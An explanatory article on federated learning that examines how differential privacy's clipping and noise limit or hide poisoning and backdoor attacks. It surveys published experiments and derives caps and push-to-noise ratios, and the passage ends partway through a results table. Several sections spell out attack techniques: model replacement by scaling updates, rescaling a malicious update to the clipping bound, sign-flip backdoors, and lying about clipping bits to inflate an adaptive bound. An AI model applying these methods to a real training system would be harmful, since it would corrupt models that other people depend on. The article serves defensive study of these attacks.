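# How differential privacy's clipping and noise affect defences against poisoning in federated learning

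## What are clipping and noise for in federated learning, and who applies them?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends back only the parameter changes, which a central server averages into the shared model. Because the server never inspects the data, a client under an attacker's control can send changes that damage the model. An honest client's changes can also leak what its data contained. To limit such leaks with a mathematical guarantee, operators often add differential privacy, which limits the length of each client's contribution (clipping) and adds random noise. Clipping and noise were introduced to protect clients, but they also alter what a malicious client can do to the model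 and how easy it is to catch.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. A round begins when the server picks $m$ clients out of the $N$ in the system and sends them the current model. On phones the choice falls only on devices that are idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. Each chosen client runs some passes of gradient descent over its own data, then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The difference is its update, $\Delta_i$, a vector with one entry for each of the model's $d$ parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model:

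$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \Delta_i$$

The original algorithm weights each client by its number of training examples. Private versions commonly use equal weights, as here, which prevents a client from gaining extra influence by overstating how much data it holds.

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical phone deployment as running for 500 to 10,000 rounds, each with 50 to 5,000 devices drawn from a million or more. A federation of organisations might have 2 to 100 clients, most of them present in every round. An attacker with one phone may therefore get a single chance to interfere, while an attacker inside one of ten hospitals gets a chance in every round.

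### How a client can poison the model

A plain average puts no limit on any one client's influence. With 100 clients in a round, a client that wants to shift the model by some vector $v$ can send $100v$, which becomes $v$ after dividing by 100. Poisoning means corrupting the shared model from inside the training process. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training examples, for instance by switching labels, and lets the training run as usual. In update poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can send anything. Data poisoning also works by altering the update, so update poisoning is at least as powerful. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it is strictly more powerful, but they knew of no formal proof.

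Some attackers want to make the model worse overall, while others want to plant a backdoor, which makes it err only on inputs they choose. In the survey's example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model handles ordinary pictures well but labels a green car "bird" whenever the mark appears. In a subtler version, the model learns to label all green cars "bird", even without a mark. Researchers measure backdoor attacks by the attack success rate, the share of backdoored test inputs that the model labels as the attacker wants. Accuracy on clean test data can stay high, so an operator who checks only that figure can miss the attack.

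### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, here the whole training process $M$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta$$

Switching between two adjacent datasets can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small $\delta$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and, without Anna's data, there is a 1% chance that training yields a model that completes some phrase with her address. With her data, the chance is at most about 2.7%, plus $\delta$. Training must be random for this bound to hold, because if a deterministic procedure gave a different model once Anna joined, that model would have probability 1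 with her data and 0 without it, which breaks the inequality for any useful $\delta$.

The definition leaves open which datasets count as adjacent. They differ by one training record under sample-level privacy, and by all the data one client contributed under user-level privacy. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) argued for the user-level version in keyboard prediction, because one person may contribute thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. A sample-level guarantee extends to groups of records, but the $\varepsilon$ for a group of 1,000 is 1,000 times the $\varepsilon$ for one, which is too large to give useful protection.

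### Why clipping has to come before the noise

To hide whether a client took part, the noise has to be large compared with the greatest difference that the client could make to the sum of updates. Updates from a neural network have no natural maximum length. Noise of standard deviation 15 blurs the presence of an update of length 15, and it does practically nothing for one of length 15,000. So the procedure first imposes a maximum, the clipping bound $S$:

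$$\mathrm{Clip}(\Delta, S) = \Delta\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

With $S = 15$, an update of length 60 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction, while an update of length 10 passes unchanged. After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most $S$, and Gaussian noise in proportion to $S$ can cover that:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i}\mathrm{Clip}(\Delta_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2S^2 I)\right)$$

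Each coordinate of the sum receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on privately fine-tuning language models, describes clipping and then adding noise as the core of the de facto standard algorithm.

McMahan and colleagues trained one language model with $S = 15$ and about 5,000 users a round. Noise of standard deviation 15 on the sum ($\sigma = 1$) became 0.003 per coordinate after the division by 5,000. Each round loses some privacy, and over 5,000 rounds on a dataset of 763,430 users the losses added up to a guarantee of $\varepsilon \approx 4.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$. The model predicted the next word correctly about 17.5% of the time, against 17.6% for a version without clipping or noise. Training took roughly sixty times as much computation, because the noise only becomes small when it is averaged over many users.

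A low clipping bound $S$ distorts many honest updates, and a high one requires more noise. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models for Google's phone keyboard and privately estimated the median length of the updates as training went on. For British English, this led them to $S = 5$, with a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round.

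### Four ways to divide the work

The formula does not specify who clips and who draws the noise. That choice determines whom the clients must trust to protect their privacy and, for poisoning, which steps run on a machine that the attacker may control.

| Arrangement | Who clips | Who adds noise | Does the server see individual updates? | What a malicious client could skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
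| Central | The server | The server, once, on the sum | Yes, without noise | Neither step |
| Distributed, with secure aggregation | Each client | Each client, a small share | No, only the noisy sum | The clipping and its noise share |
| Local | Each client | Each client, enough to protect itself alone | Yes, with noise | The clipping and the noise |
| Sample-level, on the client | Each client, on each record's gradient | Each client, at every training step | Yes, with noise | The clipping and the noise |

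In the central arrangement, clients trust the server with their raw updates. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a server that both clips the updates and adds the noise, so the guarantee holds whatever a malicious client sends. However, "central" describes only where the noise is added, and the clipping can happen on the client. In McMahan and colleagues' pseudocode for language models, each client clips its own update and the server adds the noise, and the keyboard models of Xu and colleagues work the same way. Where the clipping happens makes no difference in a simulation, but an attacker who controls a real phone can skip it.

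The distributed arrangement relies on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Clients agree on random masks that add up to zero, and each adds its mask to its update before sending it. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4, work modulo 100, and use the masks 62, 71 and 67, which sum to 200, or 0 modulo 100. The server receives 65, 76 and 71, which each look random. Their sum is 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the correct total.

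The exact total can still leak information, so each client also adds a little noise. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add, so $m$ clients who each add noise of standard deviation $s = \sigma S/\sqrt{m}$ together produce noise of standard deviation $\sigma S$, the same as a trusted server would have added. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) adapts this method to the whole numbers that the protocol requires. Clients clip, round at random (42.3 becomes 43 three times in ten) and add noise from a discrete version of the Gaussian. With 16 bits per coordinate or fewer, the results nearly matched those from central noise. The paper's theorem counts only the trustworthy clients, because a client that leaves out its share of the noise weakens everyone's privacy.

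Avent and colleagues also note that secure aggregation cannot enforce that a client's hidden input is well formed. This matters for poisoning because a server that receives only the sum of the updates cannot check whether any one of them exceeded the clipping bound, unless clients attach cryptographic proofs that their updates respect it.

Under local differential privacy, each client protects itself without relying on the server or other clients. Its own noise must be enough to protect it, so the standard deviation must be at least $\sigma S$, instead of the $\sigma S/\sqrt{m}$ used in the distributed arrangement. With 5,000 clients, $S = 15$ and $\sigma = 1$, each client adds noise of 15 per coordinate instead of about 0.21. The noise on the final average grows about seventyfold, from 0.003 to 0.21, which lowers accuracy. The server receives each update separately, but with heavy noise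 added. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) experimentally compares the local and central variants as protection against backdoors.

Real systems mix these designs. For two of their keyboard models, Xu and colleagues combined on-device clipping with secure aggregation and had the server add noise to the sum, so the server could not inspect or clip individual updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to secure enclaves, hardware-isolated environments on the server whose code outsiders can check. The enclaves run the entire training loop, including clipping and noise. A malicious phone can still upload poisoned data, but it sends no update and cannot skip the clipping or noise.

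### Why sample-level privacy does not cap a client's whole update

The method in the last row of the table, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), differs from the others by clipping the gradient of each record. At each local step, the client draws a batch of $b$ records, computes a gradient for each, and clips each gradient to length at most $C$. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds noise scaled to $C$, divides by $b$ and takes a step. This suits a federation of hospitals, where each hospital wants to protect its patients but doesn't need to hide that it took part. It protects a phone user far less, because all of that user's records concern the same person.

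DP-SGD's guarantee concerns the influence of a single record, but a malicious client can poison all of its records. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in federations that use DP-SGD, sets $C = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.05 in its first experiment. If a client with 500 records makes five passes over them in batches of 50, using plain gradient descent, it takes 50 steps. Each record enters five of those steps and directly moves the model by at most $0.05 \times 10/50 = 0.01$ in each, or 0.05 in total. The whole client can take all 50 steps in the same direction, each of length 0.5, and move the model a distance of 25 before any noise.

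Even the figure of 25 just results from the settings, and nobody enforces it. An attacker who controls the learning rate or the number of passes, as Li and colleagues assume, can raise it without changing the clipping code. The attacker can't get around user-level clipping this way when the server applies it, because the server clips the finished update, however the client computed it.

Clipping and noise limit a malicious client's influence, but they can also make its attack harder for the server to see. After user-level clipping, an update can move the average by at most $S/m$ in a round, and the noise blurs part of that effect. Many defences use a detector, a rule that compares individual updates and discards the suspicious ones. Noise on each update blurs the differences that a detector relies on, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server.

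## How far does clipping limit a malicious client?

Even without noise, clipping removes an attacker's most powerful option, sending an enormous update. The attacker can still send updates of the permitted length, round after round. Whether these are enough depends mostly on the share of clients it controls. This assumes that the server, not the client, does the clipping.

### Model replacement

Suppose an attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and wants the server to adopt it. In a round with $m$ clients and equal weights, one malicious client can send

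$$\Delta = m\,(w^* - w_{t-1})$$

The server divides by $m$ when it averages, so the new model is

$$w_t = w^* + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_i$$

Late in training, the honest updates are short and partly cancel out, so the shared model ends up very close to $w^*$. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack and named it model replacement. In the paper's notation, the client multiplies its update by $N/\eta$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server applies to the updates. This factor equals $m$ when the server moves the model by the full average.

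"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" reports that a single attacker, selected by the server for just one round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious participants were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who only poisoned training data needed 400 for the same result.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) points out that the attack requires the model to be close to convergence and the attacker to know the number of users and the size of their datasets almost exactly. Several malicious clients in one round can share the scaling. In the formula used in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li et al., 2024), $k$ colluding clients in a round of $m$ each multiply their update by $m/k$, so five clients in a round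 of 100 need a factor of only 20.

The weakness of model replacement is that the multiplied update is far longer than the honest ones, and clipping acts on length.

### The cap of kS/m

After clipping, every update has length at most $S$. If $k$ of the $m$ clients in a round are malicious, the lengths of their updates add up to at most $kS$, and averaging divides this by $m$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{malicious}}\mathrm{Clip}(\Delta_i, S)\right\rVert \le \frac{kS}{m}$$

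With $m = 100$, $k = 1$ and $S = 5$, the malicious client can move the average by at most 0.05 compared with a round in which it sent nothing. If it needed to move the model by 1, it would get at most a twentieth of the way. Compared with a round in which it sent an honest update, the difference can be as large as 0.1, because the honest update might have pointed the opposite way.

The cap applies separately in each round. Over $T$ rounds with $k$ malicious clients in each, the direct pushes can add up to $TkS/m$, so the attacker in the example can move the model a distance of 1 in 20 rounds. The final model may end up more or less than $TkS/m$ away from the one that honest clients alone would have trained, because honest clients start each round from the altered model and their updates may undo the attacker's push or carry it further.

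On phones, the server samples clients at random, and the number of malicious ones varies. If a share $p$ of all clients is malicious, a round contains $pm$ of them on average, and the average cap is

$$\frac{pm\,S}{m} = pS$$

The cap does not depend on the round size $m$, because larger rounds dilute each malicious client's influence but also include more malicious clients. An operator can therefore lower the cap only by lowering $S$ or keeping attackers out.

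The cap also assumes that all clients have equal weight. If a client can gain weight by overstating how much data it has, it can exceed the cap. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw in Multi-Metrics, a published defence that filters updates and then weights the remaining ones by their clients' self-reported data counts.

### The first test against backdoors

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) measured how clipping affects model replacement. The experiments used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits grouped by writer, with 3,383 users who each had about 100 images. Each round, 30 clients trained a small convolutional network. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens as ones only when they came from certain chosen writers. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens from those writers, so their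 training could undo the damage.

Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clipping bound. The malicious client trained the backdoor by projected gradient descent, repeatedly taking some training steps and pulling the model back if it had moved too far from the shared one. It then multiplied the resulting change by 30. To keep the final update within a bound of 3, 5 or 10, the change could be at most 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 long before multiplication. These limits equal the cap $kS/m$ for one malicious client in 30.

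In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one attacker took part in every round, and in most rounds 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but clipping to 5 did not stop it. Sun and colleagues then kept the bound at 5 and added a little Gaussian noise to each coordinate, which weakened the backdoor without hurting overall performance much. They give the noise level as 0.025 but call it the variance in the text and the standard deviation in the plot. The noise would be about six times larger if the text is right. They were not aiming for a privacy guarantee, which normally takes much more noise.

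Sun and colleagues also compared having an attacker in every round (3.3% of clients) with having one in every tenth round (0.33%), and concluded that attack success drops once fewer than 1% of clients are malicious. A backdoor that covered more writers was harder to plant, partly because more honest clients held data that contradicted it.

These results depend on the attack tested, and Sun and colleagues expected stronger attacks. They suggested that an attacker might search directly for the most harmful update within the clipping bound, or plan across many rounds.

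### Attackers who plan for the bound

Clipping hinders an attacker who ignores the bound when training a backdoored model, because shrinking the resulting update to, for example, one twentieth of its size may leave a model with no backdoor. An attacker who trains within the bound from the start avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues combined such training with edge-case backdoors, which target natural but rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to hold. In one task, the attacker labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, as "truck". In another, the attacker labelled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. Honest training corrects a backdoor only if honest clients have relevant examples. When Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled edge cases, the attack weakened, but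 it remained fairly strong even when those clients held half of the edge cases.

The CIFAR-10 experiment had 200 clients, with 10 in each round, and one attacker took part in every tenth round. Norm clipping failed to stop attackers who controlled their update and adjusted its length to fit the bound. It also failed to stop an attacker who could only alter its training data and made no effort to stay under the bound. The server clipped this attacker's updates, but each one still added part of the backdoor to the model, and the parts accumulated. Even very infrequent attacks eventually worked if training ran long enough. Wider networks, which have more spare capacity, were also easier to backdoor.

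Wang and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can require only a small change to the model. Consider a fully connected network in which a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ is enough to change the network's answer on each of the attacker's $n$ chosen inputs to the label that the attacker wants. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the privacy parameter.) Let $\rho$ be the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists one layer's activations for every example. Then there is a backdoored network whose weights in that layer differ from the original by at most

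$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\rho}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n = 100$ and $\rho = 1$, the distance is at most 1. A malicious client that can shift the average by 0.05 per round could cover it in 20 rounds if nothing counteracted the shift. The proof requires the activation matrix to have full row rank, which is only possible if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples, so it does not directly cover small networks with large training sets. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the distance, which is large when a backdoored input produces nearly the same activations as an ordinary one. This gives attackers a further reason to target unusual inputs.

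Other attacks avoid long updates. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, argue that scaling up an update makes it easier to stop by clipping. Their attack picks the roughly 1% of weights in each layer that matter least for the ordinary task, and flips signs among them so that the attacker's trigger pattern activates the network strongly. A short period of training then ties the trigger to the label the attacker wants. Sign flips can produce a short update. For example, flipping 10,000 weights of size 0.01 gives an update of length $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$.

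Yang and colleagues describe an attack that aims only to lower accuracy. The malicious client starts with an honest gradient and adds the largest multiple of the gradient's reversed signs that keeps the result's length within the clipping threshold, so the server does not clip it.

Fenaux and colleagues tested clipping under the harshest assumptions. Their attacker knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Against norm bounding the attack is a single line, which rescales the malicious update $u$ to exactly the permitted length:

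$$u' = S\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

Under clipping, one malicious client achieved an attack success rate of 90.49%, with ordinary accuracy at 87.93%. Without any defence, one client reached 99.62%, so clipping lowered the success rate by only about nine percentage points. With eight malicious clients out of 20, the rate under clipping was 99.97%. Fenaux and colleagues report that one malicious client was enough for the attack to succeed at any clipping threshold that still let the model learn properly.

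The attacker's unusual knowledge has little effect on this result. The formula uses only the threshold, and when the server clips, the attacker doesn't need to know it, because the server shortens any overlong update to length $S$. The attacker benefits most from controlling one client in 20.

Fenaux and colleagues then added a second defence, in which the server fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the amount used for training. The attacker then needed four clients instead of one, and with four it had a success rate of 67.86%. However, ordinary accuracy fell to 83.50%, and the server must have its own clean data, which many federated systems are designed to avoid collecting.

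### How many clients can an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had been testing defences against unrealistically powerful attackers. Earlier studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

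To write an update directly, an attacker must break into the device. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this means buying and modifying phones at about $25 each or renting a network of hacked ones, evading anti-abuse checks, and paying engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could steal bank logins instead. The researchers consider 0.01% of clients a practical upper limit for update poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which needs no break-in.

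They simulated populations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients on three datasets. With up to 1% of clients malicious, attacks lowered accuracy under norm bounding by less than one percentage point in most settings. When they ran their strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than five points. Two more elaborate rules, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, lost no accuracy in that long run, but the computation they need grows faster with the number of clients. Changing the number of clients per round did not noticeably change the effect of attacks on the protected models, as expected from the formula $pS$.

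Two features of the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues favour the defender. They scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so damage late in training may not show up. They also studied only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs, so a defence that did well in their tests may still let a backdoor through.

Their argument about cost also applies to backdoors, though, because a hacked phone costs the same whatever the attacker does with it. But the practical ceiling of 0.01% is not obviously safe without clipping. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment had exactly that share of malicious participants, 8 among 80,000.

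With clipping, the same share of malicious clients looks far less dangerous. At $p = 0.01\%$ and 50 clients per round, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. Over 5,000 rounds, that gives about 25 malicious updates, each of which can push the average by at most $S/50$. Their direct pushes add up to at most about $S/2$. In a federation of 20 where every client takes part in each round, a single malicious client can push that far in ten rounds.

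| Experiment | Malicious share of updates | Average cap per round | Result with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 5,000-round run | 0.1% | 0.001 S | Accuracy fell by less than 5 points |
| Wang and colleagues, one attacker every tenth round of 10 clients | 1% | 0.01 S | Edge-case backdoor succeeded |
| Sun and colleagues, one attacker in every round of 30 | 3.3% | 0.033 S | Backdoor failed at S = 3 and succeeded at S = 5 |
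| Fenaux and colleagues, one client of 20 | 5% | 0.05 S | 90.49% attack success rate |

The experiments used different models, tasks and bounds, so the caps are only roughly comparable. In each of the first two rows, malicious clients could push the model by a total of about $5S$, over 5,000 rounds in one and 500 in the other. That was enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs, but it did limited damage to general accuracy.

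The cost argument is strongest for very large systems. An attacker who wants 0.01% of a billion phones needs 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million at $25 each, before paying for anything else. In an app with 10,000 users, 1% is only 100 devices. For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that an attacker is unlikely to gain lasting control of a bank or hospital, because these organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. If an attacker did compromise one member of a 20-member federation, the federation would be in the situation that Fenaux and colleagues tested.

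Fenaux and colleagues defend worst-case testing by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume a very capable opponent so that a secure system also withstands weaker ones. This argument is a good reason to distrust clipping as the only defence in a small federation. It is little help in estimating how likely an attack is on a system with a billion users, where the main dispute is over the share of malicious clients.

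### Choosing the bound

Since the cap is proportional to $S$, lowering $S$ limits an attacker more, but it also changes what honest clients contribute. Suppose nine clients' updates would each raise a parameter by 1, and a tenth client's update, based on unusual data, would lower it by 9. Without clipping, the average is 0. With $S = 1$, the tenth client's update shrinks to −1 and the average becomes +0.8, so the model moves toward the majority. Clipping has the same effect whether the tenth client is an attacker or a hospital with rare patients. Researchers have started to address this unequal treatment, for example in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025).

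Lowering the clipping bound $S$ stops helping at some point. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, most honest updates had a length below 2, so a bound of 10 let a malicious update be at least five times as long as most honest ones. A bound of 3 reduced this to one and a half times. Once $S$ is below the length of almost every honest update, almost all updates are clipped to the same length, and lowering $S$ further shrinks honest and malicious updates alike. This slows training, and raising the server's learning rate to compensate restores the influence the attacker lost.

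The right clipping bound is hard to guess in advance. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed bounds for models trained on six tasks. The bounds ranged from 0.22 to 0.95 for a task with handwritten characters and from 16 to 135 for one with Stack Overflow posts. The length of updates also changes during training, so a bound that fits the early rounds may be too loose later.

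### Letting the updates set the bound

Andrew and colleagues therefore make the bound follow the updates. The operator picks a target $\gamma$, the share of updates that should fit under the bound without clipping. Along with its update, each client sends one bit, which is 1 if the update's length was at most $S$ and 0 if it was longer. The server averages the bits, adds noise to get $\tilde b$, and adjusts the bound:

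$$S \leftarrow S\cdot\exp\left(-0.2\,(\tilde b - \gamma)\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound $S$ tracks the median update length. If every update is longer than $S$, $\tilde b$ is about 0 and $S$ grows by about 10% a round, or tenfold in roughly 25 rounds. If 70% of the updates are within the bound, $S$ shrinks by about 4% a round. In Andrew and colleagues' experiments, clipping to the median did as well as the best fixed bound chosen in hindsight on five of the six tasks.

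The bits are private information too, so releasing a noisy count of them uses up some of the privacy budget. If the updates have noise multiplier $\sigma_1$, the count has $\sigma_2$, and one client can change either by at most one unit, the two together are as private as a single release with noise multiplier $(\sigma_1^{-2} + \sigma_2^{-2})^{-1/2}$. Andrew and colleagues use this rule, and *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* derives it again with a newer method of privacy accounting. With 100 clients per round and a target multiplier of 1, the noise on the updates has to rise by only 0.5%.

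Malicious clients can lie about their bit. The following calculation is not from Andrew and colleagues, but it follows directly from their update rule. Let $p$ be the malicious share of a round and $F(S)$ the share of honest clients whose updates fit under $S$. If all malicious clients report 0, as though their updates had been too long, the average bit is $(1-p)F(S)$. The bound stops moving when this equals $\gamma$, which happens at

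$$F(S) = \frac{\gamma}{1-p}$$

If they all report 1 instead, the average is $p + (1-p)F(S)$, and the bound settles at

$$F(S) = \frac{\gamma - p}{1-p}$$

With a target of 0.5 and 10% liars, the bound falls between the 0.44 and 0.56 quantiles of the honest lengths, since $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$ and $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The effect on the bound depends on how widely the honest lengths vary. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, about two thirds of honest updates are between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median length. Lying then raises the bound, and with it the cap $kS/m$, by only about 7%. At the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, the effect is negligible.

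Higher targets are much easier to manipulate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10% liars, the formula gives $F(S) = 1$, so the bound settles only once it exceeds every honest update. With 20% liars it never settles, because the average bit cannot rise above 0.8. $S$ then grows by about 2% a round, or more than sevenfold in 100 rounds, and clipping gradually stops limiting any client. With a target of 0.5, liars must make up more than half of the clients in a round to have this effect.

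A malicious client can still manipulate the bits if the server sees the updates and computes the bits itself. The client sends an overlong update, which the server counts as too long and then clips to length $S$, so the attacker still contributes an update of the maximum length. Secure aggregation makes the problem worse, because a client could send −1,000 in place of a bit and the server would see only the total. An operator can put a fixed cap on $S$, but choosing it requires a rough estimate of how long honest updates are, which adaptive clipping was meant to make unnecessary.

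## What does the noise add to the protection that clipping gives?

Even after clipping, malicious updates that push the model in the same direction add up over the rounds, while the noise is random in each round and partly cancels out. Whether the noise can mask these updates depends on how long training lasts and how often the malicious clients take part.

### A steady push against random noise

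Suppose $k$ malicious clients take part in every round and always send an update of length $S$ in the same direction. After $T$ rounds, their updates add up to a length of $kST$ in that direction.

The noise on the sum has standard deviation $\sigma S$ per coordinate. Gaussian noise of this kind is equally strong in every direction, so its component along the attacker's direction also has standard deviation $\sigma S$. The variances of independent rounds add, which gives a standard deviation of $\sigma S\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The ratio of push to noise is

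$$\frac{kST}{\sigma S\sqrt{T}} = \frac{k\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

The clipping bound $S$ cancels out of the ratio of push to noise. Lowering $S$ reduces how far an attacker can move the model, but it reduces the noise by the same factor, so the noise hides the push no better. If the server samples clients and each takes part in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, the push falls to $kqST$ while the noise stays the same, so the ratio becomes about $kq\sqrt{T}/\sigma$.

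Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $T = 1{,}000$ and one client is malicious. If that client takes part in every round, like a hospital in a small federation, the ratio is about 32, and the noise changes how far the attacker moves the model by only about 3%. If it takes part in 1% of rounds, like a phone, it gets about ten pushes and the ratio is 0.3. In roughly 38% of such runs, the noise moves the model further back than the attacker moves it forward. With no attacker, the noise would move the model at least as far towards the backdoor as those ten pushes in the same share of runs, so the pushes cannot reliably plant the backdoor.

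The ratio grows in proportion to the number of malicious clients. In McMahan and colleagues' language-model run, with about 5,000 of 763,430 users per round, 5,000 rounds and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio for a single user is 0.46. If 0.01% of the users (76 people) were malicious, the ratio would be 35.

Honest clients' updates add up in the same way. If $m$ honest clients agree on a direction, their joint push is $m/k$ times as strong as the attackers', so noise can hide one client's update while the combined update of 5,000 stays visible. In a federation of 20, the gap between one client's update and the combined update is much smaller. The noise also spreads over all $d$ parameters, and its total length on the sum is about $\sigma S\sqrt{d}$ per round. For a model with a million parameters and $\sigma = 1$, that is 1,000 times the longest update a client may send, which is why the noise reduces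 accuracy.

The ratio of 32 assumes that nothing undoes the push. If honest training removes a share $\rho$ of any displacement in each round, old pushes and old noise both fade, and the ratio settles at about $k\sqrt{2/\rho}/\sigma$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio for one client that is present in every round settles at only about 4.5. An attack can therefore fail in an experiment even though $k\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ is large.

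### Privacy accounting bounds the same ratio

Someone trying to find out whether Anna took part also looks for a signal that the noise has to hide, in this case the trace her updates leave in the published models. A malicious client that steadily pushes the model in one direction leaves the clearest trace that clipping allows. If it could reliably plant a backdoor, anyone could learn that it had taken part by testing for the backdoor.

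For a single release, a standard rule says that the noise multiplier

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

is enough for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below 1. With full participation, $T$ rounds protect a client as well as one release with multiplier $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, which is one divided by the push-to-noise ratio for $k = 1$. Noise set by this rule therefore holds a single client's ratio to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$. For $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon$ close to 1, that is about 0.21.

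When the server samples clients, the match is approximate. Privacy accounting assumes an observer who sees the model after every round, and over many rounds it replaces $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ with about $q\sqrt{T(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}$. In the phone example, this raises the value from 0.32 to 0.41. For larger $\sigma$ the two values are nearly equal. Noise thus protects against a few malicious clients to the degree that it protects the privacy of a few clients, and the next section proves this.

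The argument fails for DP-SGD, whose $\varepsilon$ covers only one record. Suppose all $m$ clients follow the protocol with batches of $b$ records, and the $k$ malicious ones line up every gradient in their batches. The push-to-noise ratio after a single local step is then

$$\frac{kC/m}{\sigma C/(b\sqrt{m})} = \frac{kb}{\sigma\sqrt{m}}$$

where $C$ is the bound on each record's gradient. With $m = 30$, $b = 50$ and $\sigma = 1$, one malicious client reaches 9 in one step, and the ratio keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps.

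### The first measurements

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro were the first to measure how local and central differential privacy affect backdoors in federated learning, in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020, published 2022). Their central variant clips and adds noise at the server. They use "local differential privacy" to mean DP-SGD on each client, so an $\varepsilon$ of 3 is a different guarantee in each variant.

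The main experiment ran for 300 rounds with one attacker in every round. For recognising handwritten digits (EMNIST), the backdoor was a single changed pixel. For classifying small photos (CIFAR-10), it was red cars labelled as cats. For predicting the next word in Reddit comments, it was chosen endings for three sentences about London. For judging whether tweets were positive or negative (Sentiment140), it was the phrase "I feel great" labelled as negative. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then the ordinary accuracy, in percent. The Reddit ranges cover the three sentences, and a dash marks an accuracy that the paper shows only in a plot.

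| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 78–83 / 19 | 95 / 80 |
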